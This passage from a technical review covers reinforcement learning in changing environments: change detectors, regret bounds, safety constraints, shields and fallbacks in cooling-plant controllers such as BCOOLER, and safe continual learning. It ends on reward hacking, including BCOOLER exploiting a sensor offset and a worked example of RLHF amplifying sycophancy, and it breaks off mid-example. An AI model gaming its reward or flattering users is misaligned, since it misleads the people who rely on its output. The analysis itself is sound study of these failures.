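The alarm sounds if any split scores above ln(n^1.5/δ), where n is the length of the record and δ is the tolerance for false alarms. The experiments use δ = 1/√T, where T is the number of trials, or about 0.45 per cent in a run of 50,000. With σ = 1, typical data would then trigger the alarm about 147 trials after A's drop, by which point the loss would be 44. With σ = 0.5, it would take about 33 trials.

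A 100-trial window reacts faster than the detector when σ is 1, but it makes more mistakes while nothing is changing. In simulations of nine kinds of bandit problem, with about nine to 660 sudden changes, DAL lost less reward than the competing methods.

Gradual drift is harder for a detector than abrupt change because there may be no clear before and after. Experiments compared DAL with WeightUCB, a discounting method that was given the true amount of change. At the slowest drifts tested, WeightUCB lost 7.3 times as much as DAL in one reward model and 3.4 times as much in another. At faster drifts, WeightUCB did better than DAL in two of the three models. Slow drift looks almost stationary over a short period, but fast drift makes estimates obsolete before the detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

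DAL's forced trials are also rare. With ten actions to probe in a run of 50,000 trials, its formula schedules the second round of probes about 165,000 trials after the first, which is past the end of the run, unless an alarm intervenes. Detection then depends largely on the actions that the bandit algorithm chooses. In the experiments with a finite set of actions, the detector monitored those ordinary trials as well. The team also found in tests that a rule that learns which actions to probe could shorten the detection delay.

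In a Markov decision process, both the rewards and the dynamics can change. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) devotes occasional episodes to random actions and uses the results only to detect change. For each combination of state, action and step, its detector keeps one record of the reward and another for each possible next state. Because these records are separate, a run of hot days does not register as a change in the plant.

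The method needs a lot of data. A problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode needs 20,000 reward records and two million transition records. The theory also requires that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability and that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect evidence between them.

### Forecasting the next change

The methods so far react after a change has begun. If a change follows a trend, a system can instead prepare for where the trend leads. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing this. The method estimates how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode by reweighting the recorded rewards according to how likely that policy was to take the recorded actions. It then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to forecast performance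 in future episodes. Finally, it adjusts the policy to raise this forecast rather than average past performance.

Suppose one policy would have scored 60, 50 and 40 in the last three episodes, and another 30, 35 and 40. The first has the higher average, 50 against 35. But a straight line through each set of scores predicts 30 for the first policy and 45 for the second. The formula behind this forecast is

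next score = −⅔ × (first score) + ⅓ × (second score) + 4⁄3 × (third score)

The oldest episode has a negative weight because a higher score in that episode makes the decline since then steeper. Discounting can shrink an old episode's influence but can't make it negative.

In three simulated problems, this method handled change better than two methods that adapted to recent data. It assumes that every policy's performance changes smoothly and that the system's own actions do not cause the change. The first assumption fails when something breaks down suddenly, and the second fails when users tire of an app's prompts.

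Other methods forecast the environment instead of the score. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that predicts the next version of the environment from recent observations, then trains on simulated experience in that version until the next episode begins.

In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) forecast sensor errors. They assume that every reading is off by a constant amount during an episode and that this offset changes between episodes. A general-purpose time-series model predicts the next offsets from past ones, and a second model infers the true state from recent movements. For example, if a robot in a maze moves north three steps and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall, whatever its position sensor reads.

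The system combines the two estimates without retraining the policy. It outperformed the alternatives on standard simulated tasks with offsets taken from real time series. However, it handles only offsets added to the readings and assumes that the dynamics and rewards stay the same, so it could correct a thermometer that reads two degrees high but could not adapt to a worn pump.

### What guarantees are possible

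Dynamic regret is the standard measure for comparing these methods. Over T trials it is

dynamic regret = Σₜ (expected reward of the best action at time t − expected reward of the chosen action at time t)

In the first example, regret is 200 for the learner that averages everything and 12 for the one with a 100-trial window. If a method's regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, T, its average loss per trial shrinks towards zero over a long run. When nothing changes, good bandit algorithms achieve regret of order √T. Over a million trials that is around 1,000, or an average loss of 0.001 per trial.

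Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how much worse this becomes when rewards change. They limit the total change with a variation budget, V. With K actions, they prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times

(K × V)^⅓ × T^⅔

and that a suitable algorithm nearly matches this.

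In outline, the proof for a fixed number of actions divides the run of T steps into blocks of length L. In each block, one randomly chosen action has an average reward ε higher than the rest. If ε is about 1/√L, no learner can reliably identify the better action before the block ends, so it loses about ε × L = √L per block and T/√L over the whole run. The changes between blocks use about ε × T/L = T/L^1.5 of the budget V. Setting this equal to V gives L = (T/V)^⅔ and a total loss of about V^⅓ × T^⅔.

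Dividing by T gives an average loss of about (V/T)^⅓, the cube root of the change per trial. If V is fixed, this shrinks as the run gets longer. But if rewards keep changing by 0.001 per trial, V grows in proportion to T and the average loss stays at around 0.1, up to a constant factor, even after a billion trials. No algorithm can then guarantee that its average loss will approach zero, because what it learns goes out of date as fast as it learns more. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) conclude that the same holds for reinforcement learning in general. Under gradual, continuous change, the average loss can approach zero only if the environment's rate of change does too.

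This limit applies to worst-case guarantees, where the past carries no information about the next good action. Seasonal changes also use up the budget every year, but a system that recognises winter can do much better than the worst-case bound. Even when changes follow no pattern, adapting can be much better than not adapting.

For Markov decision processes, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a bound for a sliding-window method, and *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) gives one for RestartQ-UCB. The table shows how these two bounds and DARLING's grow with the amount of change and the length of the run, leaving out other factors. T counts episodes for DARLING and steps in the other rows.

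| Problem and method | Growth of regret | Best possible growth in T? |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with variation budget V | V^⅓ × T^⅔ | Yes |
| Decision process, sliding window | V^¼ × T^¾ | No |
| Decision process, scheduled restarts | V^⅓ × T^⅔ | Yes |
| Decision process with N sudden changes, detection | √(N × T) | Yes, under the conditions on spacing and reachability |

The omitted factors matter in practice. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes, DARLING's full bound is of order √(S × A × H³ × N × T). A learner can never lose more than H × T, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds roughly S × A × H × N. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps per episode and five changes, that is 100,000 episodes, or more than 270 years at one episode a day.

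DARLING did better in simulation than this suggests, earning the most reward on ten benchmarks, each with 50,000 episodes and an average of up to 659 changes. Almost all of these tests violated the theorem's assumptions, so the results support the method more than the theorem.

The history of the MASTER algorithm shows the risk of relying on theory alone. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) presented it as a way to turn almost any stationary algorithm into one with optimal dynamic regret, without knowing how much the environment would change. MASTER runs copies of the algorithm over periods of different lengths and restarts when their results are inconsistent with a stationary environment.

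In 2024, Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that the MASTER algorithm's tests for change cannot trigger in any run shorter than 1.24 billion steps, and that even a simple two-action bandit needs 143 billion. In runs of practical length, MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. The DARLING paper, also by Gerogiannis and colleagues, later reported an error in MASTER's proof that they believe cannot be repaired. The proof assumes that a certain event has occurred without adjusting a probability that depends on it, and the value used for that probability would be wrong even without the assumption.

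### Adapting in a running system

Operators also need to keep a system working while it learns. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues propose a framework for this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022). A detector identifies the current environment, each environment has its own policy, and a safety monitor switches to a fallback when the system enters an unsafe state. The system explores once for each new environment and afterwards relies mainly on what it has learned.

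The main test concerned slow requests in a web service. If a server doesn't reply before a timeout, the service sends a duplicate request to another server. A shorter timeout speeds up more of the slow requests but adds load, and the best value depends on the traffic. Every half second, the learner chose a timeout between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or no duplication. Its reward was minus the 95th-percentile delay, the time within which 95 per cent of requests finish. The servers were simulated, but the traffic came from a production cluster.

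The team tested what happened without each part of the framework. *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, by Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, is a shorter account of the same case. It reports that a policy trained in advance and then frozen had higher delays than a policy trained for the current traffic, by 188 per cent in one workload and 38 per cent in another. A policy that explored only once, at the start, also failed when new workloads arrived.

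The fallback turned off request duplication when any queue passed 50 requests, and returned control to the learner when all queues were below three. Without the fallback, delays during exploration were sometimes ten times higher than the worst delay with it, and in some runs the learner never recovered. Once the queues were long enough, every request exceeded the longest timeout, so the service duplicated all of them and the queues grew further. Only turning duplication off could clear the queues, but the learner kept reaching states it had never seen and could not learn to do this in time.

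Removing the separate experts caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The network stores everything in the same weights, so long training on one workload overwrites what it learned from others. Telling a single network which workload was active helped when workloads alternated quickly, because the network then trained on all of them, but not when each workload lasted a long time. The separate experts tolerated a detector that was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

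A common alternative is to store past experience in a replay buffer and keep training one network on a mix of old and new data. The team tried four kinds of buffer, and each had a weakness.

| Experience in the buffer | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Recent data only | Forgot earlier workloads |
| Almost everything | Learned a new workload poorly, since it made up a tiny share of the data |
| Half recent, half from the whole history | Forgot a workload that had been absent for a long time |
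| An equal share for each workload | Did worse than the half-and-half buffer when a rare workload first appeared late in training |

Delays could be 10 milliseconds in one workload and 500 in another, so without rescaling, the network improved on the slow workload at the expense of the others.

On a day of real, gradually changing traffic, the full framework beat a single continually trained network by 22 per cent on average. A general-purpose change detector, which signals a change when a learned model no longer predicts the system well, did worse than the single network. It works only if conditions stay the same for some time after each change, and real traffic was too noisy and irregular. The team's own detector used two features they knew to be important, request arrival rate and job size.

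That result is a reason to be cautious about DAL and DARLING, whose theory makes a similar assumption about the time between changes. They are newer and use different tests, so they might do better on this traffic, but their success on simulated benchmarks isn't enough to show that they would.

In a second simulated test, the framework set the quality of streamed video for five groups of users. Separate experts performed about as well as policies trained in advance for each group. They also outperformed a standard rule that used no learning, while a single network did not.

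### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. This differs from forgetting, because a controller that forgets performs badly when winter returns but can relearn how to operate in winter, whereas one that has lost plasticity struggles to learn even from plentiful new data.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed that neural networks can lose their ability to learn new tasks. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks learned early tasks well, but after thousands of tasks they learned new ones no better than a much simpler linear model. The team found a similar decline when they used reinforcement learning to train a simulated four-legged robot whose grip on the ground changed from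 time to time. Continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values preserved its ability to learn.

In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang and colleagues (2025) linked the loss of plasticity to "churn", the unintended changes that each update makes to a network's outputs for inputs not used in that update. Reducing churn improved learning on several sets of simulated tasks. In 2026, researchers were still working on how to combine plasticity with memory, for example in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*.

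Remedies for forgetting and lost plasticity can conflict. A full restart restores the ability to learn but erases what the network had learned, and protecting old weights leaves less capacity for new learning. Separate experts reduce the conflict, but an expert that trains for years could still lose plasticity.

### Choices left to designers

All these methods have settings that designers cannot choose from the data alone. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) shows that the best window length for linear bandits is proportional to (T/V)^⅔, where T is the number of rounds and V is the total amount of change in the environment. If the environment changes eight times as much, the window should be a quarter as long. But nobody knows V in advance. A designer who picks the window without it still gets a guarantee, but the bound grows in proportion to V + 1 instead of V^⅓, which makes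 it 4.5 times larger when V is 8.

With an alarm, the designer has to decide which changes are worth a restart. Guarding against false alarms adds a fairly short delay. In the first example, with σ = 1, making the tolerance δ about 450 times stricter delays the alarm from about 147 trials to 216. Small changes take much longer to detect. If A dropped to 0.7 instead of 0.5, the alarm would take about 576 trials at the original setting. A drop to 0.9 might never trigger it, but missing that change would do no harm, since A would still be better than B. However, DAL resets everything after any alarm, including one caused by a change in an action that nobody should use.

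Designers also decide which environments a detector can recognise and which variables it watches. Hamadanian and colleagues' detector worked because they knew what mattered in web traffic. None of these settings helps when new equipment calls for a redesign.

How much loss from exploration is acceptable depends on who bears it. In the second example, trying B on every twentieth trial lost 1 per cent of A's reward, which an advertising platform might readily accept. DARLING's probing episodes choose every action at random, which is harmless in a simulated maze. In a chilled-water plant that serves a clinic, a random set-point on a hot afternoon could overheat a ward, even if the average loss were only 1 per cent.

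## Keeping actions within safety limits

If a random set-point overheats the clinic, the energy saved that month does not make up for it. Engineers therefore keep the temperature limit separate from the reward. They have to decide how strict the limit should be and how to keep the controller within it when the effects of its actions are uncertain.

### Average limits and limits at every step

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function, C, and a maximum cost, d, to the ordinary decision process. (A real plant has several of each.) For the clinic, C could be 1 for every five-minute step in which the rooms are too warm and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

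R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

while keeping the expected value of

C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …

at or below d. If the rooms are too warm in a share p of all steps, the expected discounted cost is p/(1 − γ), which is 100p when γ is 0.99. Setting d to 1 therefore allows overheating in 1 per cent of steps, or about 14 minutes a day.

This limit applies only to the average, so a policy that overheats every clinic for 14 minutes a day meets it, and so does a policy that overheats one clinic in 100 all day, every day, and keeps the rest cool. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) contrasts such average limits with stricter kinds. A chance constraint caps the probability of a violation. A limit on conditional value at risk caps the average over the worst cases. Under the second policy, the worst five clinics in 100 have an average cost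 of 20, far above 1. A hard constraint, the strictest kind, applies at every step.

Engineers can easily enforce a hard constraint on an action, for example by refusing any chilled-water set-point above 45°F. A hard constraint on an outcome is much more difficult to enforce, because a clinic's temperature an hour from now depends on the weather and the number of visitors as well as the set-point.

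### Penalties, shields and fallbacks

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − β × cost

Suppose that letting the clinic overheat for one step saves 4 units of energy. With a penalty of β = 5, the violation loses 1 unit overall, so the learner avoids it. If a heatwave raises the saving to 8 units, the same violation gains 3 units, so the learner lets the clinic overheat. A penalty that worked in testing can therefore fail when conditions change.

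Lagrangian methods adjust β during training, raising it while the policy's average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. The policy can still break the limit while β is too low, and one value may not suit every situation. Rawat describes how the developers of YouTube's video-encoding controller dealt with this second problem. Each video had a bit budget, and no single value of β was best for all videos and budgets. The developers therefore trained the controller by comparing each result with its own past results on the same video. A result counted as a win if it overshot the budget by less than before or, if the overshoot was equal, gave a better picture. The learned controller went over budget on 20 per cent of 3,062 test clips, compared with 64 per cent for the standard encoder. A few extra bits do little harm in a video, but a clinic could not accept a controller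 that broke its temperature limit one day in five.

A shield, or action filter, checks each action just before the system carries it out and replaces any that would break a limit. It can block violations during use even when the policy has learned badly, whereas a penalty only discourages them during training. The shield needs either a rule about the action itself or a prediction of the action's effects.

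If no permitted action remains, a fallback must take over and work from whatever state the learner has left. In Hamadanian and colleagues' web service, turning off duplicate requests let the queues shrink. A cooling plant's old controller might need an hour to cool a building that is already hot, so it has to take over before the building reaches its temperature limit.

### How BCOOLER chooses set-points

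BCOOLER, the controller in the two-building cooling trial, combines a shield with a fallback. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tested it with Trane, which supplies building management systems. The team had considered penalizing violations but found it very hard to get specific penalty values. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reports 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. An action limit might cap a chiller's set-point, while a reading limit might require the water supply to stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes.

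Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to about 100,000 combinations of set-points and equipment switches that satisfy all the action limits. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 readings will reach. If a reading has an upper limit u, BCOOLER keeps a combination only when

mean prediction + α × spread ≤ u

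The spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions, and α is 1. If the limit is 45°F, a combination with a mean prediction of 44.6 and a spread of 0.2 scores 44.8 and passes. Another with a mean of 44.4 and a spread of 0.8 scores 45.2, so BCOOLER discards it, although its mean prediction is lower.

From the remaining combinations, BCOOLER usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5 per cent of steps it explores, favouring combinations whose energy use looks promising but uncertain. These have also passed the filter, so exploration is less risky than choosing set-points at random. However, the filter also removes actions whose effects on the readings are uncertain, so BCOOLER collects no data that would reduce that uncertainty.

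Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to Trane's controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted combination. Staff on either side could also switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and only Trane could then switch it back on.

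### When the predictions are wrong

BCOOLER can guarantee that its actions stay within their limits because it checks them directly. It keeps the readings within their limits only if its predictions are right, and its ten networks can agree on a wrong prediction because they have the same design and learn from the same data. If a pump fails overnight, all ten may confidently predict the flow that it delivered yesterday. The team retrained the networks every day on all the data so far, but a day adds only about 300 records, so thousands of older ones could outweigh the evidence of a fault for some time.

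Early versions of the networks often ignored the actions and predicted from the state alone, because they were trained on records in which the old rule-based controller had made many of the same choices throughout. Their predictions still looked accurate on the old data. A filter built on such a network would be useless, because the network would predict the same readings for every action and the filter would accept or reject them all. The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They then cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old controller had left about ten times as much data.

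The 15-minute horizon was too short for some decisions. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the controller should turn one off only if the others can handle the load for that long. The engineers wrote rules for choosing how many chillers to run and left the other settings to the learned part of the controller. They did not let BCOOLER control the order in which chillers take turns, because the effects of that choice last for weeks.

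A limit on a sensor reading also depends on the sensor's accuracy. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, which had a limit of 45°F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a main reading of 45°F. This saves energy if the main sensor is correct, but if that sensor were reading too low, the water would be too warm even though the reading was within the limit.

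Much of the manual work went into specifying the limits. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in mathematical form. One limit compared a temperature with a nested formula containing six other quantities. Some limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action, so the engineers traced the conflicts and resolved them with Trane. They also compared BCOOLER's choices with the old controller's. Several times, they found that BCOOLER's limits ruled out useful actions the old controller had taken, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits.

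BCOOLER kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. At times the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team could not run the plant with and without each safeguard during the short trial, so nobody knows how many violations the filter prevented.

### What the energy tests measured

BCOOLER ran at a university's cooling plant and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site it alternated daily with the rule-based controller for three months, so that both ran under similar weather and building loads. The team excluded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant.

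They also compared the controllers only during hours with similar temperature and load, which keeps differences in these conditions from distorting the result. Suppose the old controller uses 100 units an hour in mild weather and 200 in hot weather, while the new one uses 88 and 190. If 60 per cent of the new controller's hours are hot but only 40 per cent of the old one's are, the new controller averages 149 units and the old one 140. The new controller looks 7 per cent worse, although it saves 12 per cent in mild weather and 5 per cent in hot weather.

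The savings of about 9 and 13 per cent come from this comparison. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers before the trial, so savings over a typical untuned plant might be larger. But both tests took place between seasons, so the figures may overstate what BCOOLER would save in a hot summer, when its advantage is usually smaller.

### Google's safeguards

BCOOLER grew out of an earlier system for cooling Google's data centres. From 2016, that system recommended actions and operators carried them out by hand. The operators found this too much work and asked for automatic control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly.

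Gasparik and colleagues mention eight safety mechanisms and explain several. The AI system estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence. It then checks the chosen actions against a list of limits the data centre's operators wrote. When the instructions arrive from the cloud, the local control system checks them again against its own limits. Operators can switch from AI control back to the on-site rules at any time.

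The second check can catch a wrong instruction caused by a fault in the cloud software if the local limits cover it. But if both lists allow a set-point that is too warm for today's load, both checks will pass it. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for more safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

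It is unclear whether this system used reinforcement learning. Rawat does not count it as a confirmed case without a public first-hand source showing that it was more than predictive control, which forecasts the results of actions and picks the best. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes BCOOLER's core algorithm as "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". Most of its authors worked at DeepMind or Google, so this is good evidence that the algorithms are similar, but it doesn't give the details Rawat asks for. The distinction matters little for safety, because a filter that relies on learned forecasts has the same weakness in either kind of system.

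### A controller trained only on records

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the temperature limit in the reward. They trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China, then ran it there for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The policy set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit. The limit for the air supplied to the servers was 25°C, and for each sensor reading T the reward included a penalty proportional to

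ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

The penalty is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. Because it starts to grow before the air reaches the limit, it encourages the policy to keep the temperature some way below the limit.

As another safeguard, the data centre's operator limited how many cooling units the policy controlled. At first it controlled only four in each room, and the usual controllers ran the rest. After good results the operator allowed six, and eventually all ten or eleven. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violations. Even if every hour were an independent test, 2,000 hours without a violation would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with one violation every four weeks. The evidence is weaker than that because neighbouring hours resemble each other.

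The team compared several methods on a small test rig with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22°C. Two of the other learning methods used little energy but let the air get too warm. The team's own policy stayed within the limit in every six-hour test, and its energy use changed little when they made the temperature penalty five or ten times larger. In these tests, the size of the penalty therefore mattered less than how well a method learned from limited records.

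To avoid abrupt changes, the system averages the policy's latest output with its previous four. Because the policy makes a decision every five minutes, a sudden switch to full cooling would take 20 minutes to take full effect. That delay may be harmless in a room that warms slowly, but it could be too long after a cooling unit fails. The team also planned to retrain only every few months, which suits slow wear better than a sudden fault.

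The savings from the three cooling systems are hard to compare.

| System | Compared with | What the figure measures | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER | Tuned rules on alternate days | Energy used by the chiller plant | 9% and 13% |
| Google, 2018 | The same sites before AI control | Energy per unit of cooling | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| Zhan and colleagues | Standard controllers in periods with similar server load | Energy used by the air-cooling units relative to the servers | 14–21% |

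In one of Zhan and colleagues' server rooms, the air-cooling units drew about 24 kilowatts under standard control and about 20 under the learned policy, while the servers drew about 550. The 16 per cent saving on those units therefore equals less than 1 per cent of the servers' electricity use. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. People still cite the best-known figure, a cut of up to 40 per cent that Google reported in 2016. An operator with a well-tuned plant and a hot climate would do better to run an alternating-day test than to rely on any of these numbers.

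### Whether agents forget their limits

None of these cooling trials tested whether a controller still respects its limits after learning to handle new conditions. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) examined this in simulation in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. Their problem definition requires a policy to meet its cost limits in the current conditions and in all those it trained on earlier, and allows its reward in the earlier ones to fall only slightly.

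The study tested eight methods on three simulated robots, with five runs for each pairing of method and robot, though one method ran out of memory on two of the robots. A two-legged runner and a four-legged walker had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and every million steps the simulator removed or restored some of their legs. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, and its task changed every two million steps. The agents had access to the timing of each change. The safety limits applied to averages, so violations counted against an agent but did not end the run.

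These are the results for the runner and the arm. Lower costs mean fewer or smaller violations. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduces forgetting by penalising changes to network weights that were important for earlier tasks.

| Method | Runner's reward | Runner's cost | Arm's success rate | Arm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning (PPO) | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
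| Updates constrained by the cost limit (CPO) | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Penalty weight adjusted by feedback (CPPO-PID) | 1,488 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC and a fixed penalty (Safe EWC) | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Protecting old weights by adding EWC to PPO barely reduced speed-limit violations. Coursey and colleagues also tried giving less protection to weights that had led to violations, so that the agent could unlearn unsafe habits, but the runner's safety cost stayed high, at 6,294.

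CPO showed the clearest sign of forgetting. When the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, violations rose sharply, although the mug and the limit on tipping it had not changed. That rise could reflect an unfamiliar task, but violations rose again when the button task returned later in the sequence, which suggests that the agent had lost some of what it had learned about avoiding the mug.

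Safe EWC avoided these rises, and Coursey and colleagues conclude that it maintained its constraints. But its success rate was 14 per cent, so the arm may seldom have reached the mug because it seldom got as far as the button. The arm's costs also varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 246,000 for plain PPO, that small differences in that column mean little. The runner's results are more convincing because Safe EWC had a lower cost and a higher reward than CPO.

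The team also moved the penalty from the reward to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises when it adjusts the network. The runner's cost rose from 393 to 6,423. The penalty probably had no effect in its new place, because the reward, cost and forgetting score are all identical to those of PPO with EWC and no penalty. The team suggests instead that it was too weak. Training adjusts each weight according to how changing it would change the loss, and changing the weights does not change a cost already recorded. Anyone adding a safety penalty should therefore check that it changes the policy.

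### Limits that adapt to conditions

A fixed limit can become too loose or too strict as conditions change. A following distance that is safe in light traffic may be too short when other drivers are aggressive. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested LILAC+, a system that changes such limits during use. In a driving simulator, a car had to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, driver behaviour and sensor noise varied.

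LILAC+ adjusts the limits in three ways. It requires larger gaps when it predicts riskier traffic. It tightens the limits further when it predicts that conditions will change faster than it has recently adapted. It also divides the remaining violation budget over the remaining steps, so a budget of 10 with 100 steps left allows 0.1 per step, or less when the predicted risk is high. A shield then replaces any action that breaks the current limits.

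| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive limits | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits prevented 97 per cent of the violations but reduced the reward by a third. Adaptive limits prevented two-thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by a further 8 per cent. The reward fell by about 0.4 units for each violation that the fixed limits prevented, and by about 3 units for each additional violation that the adaptive limits prevented.

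Stricter fixed limits might have achieved the same result, but the main comparison did not include them. However, the car kept less clearance with adaptive limits than with fixed ones, which suggests that it was not simply more cautious everywhere. A more serious weakness is that LILAC+ read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to estimate them. Tomashevskiy guarantees safety only if the estimates are accurate and there is a permitted action or a workable fallback.

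A later study by Tomashevskiy addressed part of this weakness. Its system infers the traffic conditions from the car's recent experience and forecasts how they will change. It then draws a region around the forecast, wide enough to cover most of its past forecast errors, and looks for actions that are safe throughout that region. If it finds none, the car brakes. The table shows the results when conditions changed often, averaged over two learning algorithms.

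| Safety method | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed limit | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Limit based on current conditions | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecast without allowance for error | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Forecast with allowance for error | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Forecasting alone helped only slightly, but allowing for forecast errors cut collisions by a further 90 per cent. This allowance is a more careful version of BCOOLER's margin because it is based on measured errors instead of disagreement among networks. It still assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which may not be true after an unprecedented change.

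Here the adaptive limits gave a higher reward than the fixed limit, so safety does not always reduce performance. A fixed limit has to be strict enough for the worst traffic, so it also slows the car in light traffic. But the car with the fewest collisions also drove closest to other vehicles, so it would have less room for error if real drivers behaved differently from simulated ones.

### Who sets the limits and who revises them

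People set the original limits in all the cooling systems. Facility managers and Trane drew up BCOOLER's list with the engineers, and data-centre operators wrote Google's. Zhan and colleagues took their 25°C limit from industry practice and set another, on the air leaving each cooling unit, after consulting on-site engineers. The software engineers could not tell by themselves which limits were necessary, and the people who knew the plant could not always express its limits in a form the software could use.

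People also revised the limits. Trane helped to relax BCOOLER's limits, and the data centre's operator decided when Zhan and colleagues could control more units. LILAC+ automates part of this work. People still choose the goal, such as avoiding collisions, but the system sets the gap needed to meet it at each moment.

Tightening a limit automatically is usually less dangerous than relaxing one. An unnecessary tightening wastes energy or slows the car, though it can also leave no permitted action and trigger the fallback. A mistaken relaxation can cause the harm the limit was meant to prevent. LILAC+ can both tighten and relax limits. If the car reaches its last 20 steps with its budget of 10 untouched, the basic allowance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per step, which permits riskier driving because the earlier driving was safe. In a clinic, a month without overheating would be a poor reason to allow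 overheating on the last afternoon. Designers can avoid this by letting the software tighten limits on its own but requiring a person who knows the plant to approve any relaxation.

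## Rewards that no longer measure what people want

Safety limits cover only the harms that somebody thought to list. Within those limits, a system learns whatever raises its reward, which is nearly always a measurable proxy for a purpose that designers can't measure. For example, the makers of a coding assistant want it to write useful code, but they can only count how many of its edits programmers keep. This count usually reflects usefulness, but a programmer may keep an edit with a fault that nobody has found yet, or delete a good one after a change of plan. Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

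### How training widens the gap

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a reward can look sound before training and fail afterwards. A language model has three possible answers to a question. The reward is 60 per cent real quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Share before training | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
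|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

An engineer who checked this reward on the untrained model would nearly always compare A with B and find that the better answer scores higher. C has the worst quality and the highest reward, but the untrained model hardly ever produces it.

Training makes high-reward answers more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for this. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear.) In the formula, β measures how hard training pushes towards reward and away from the original model:

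new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Applied to the three answers, it gives these results.

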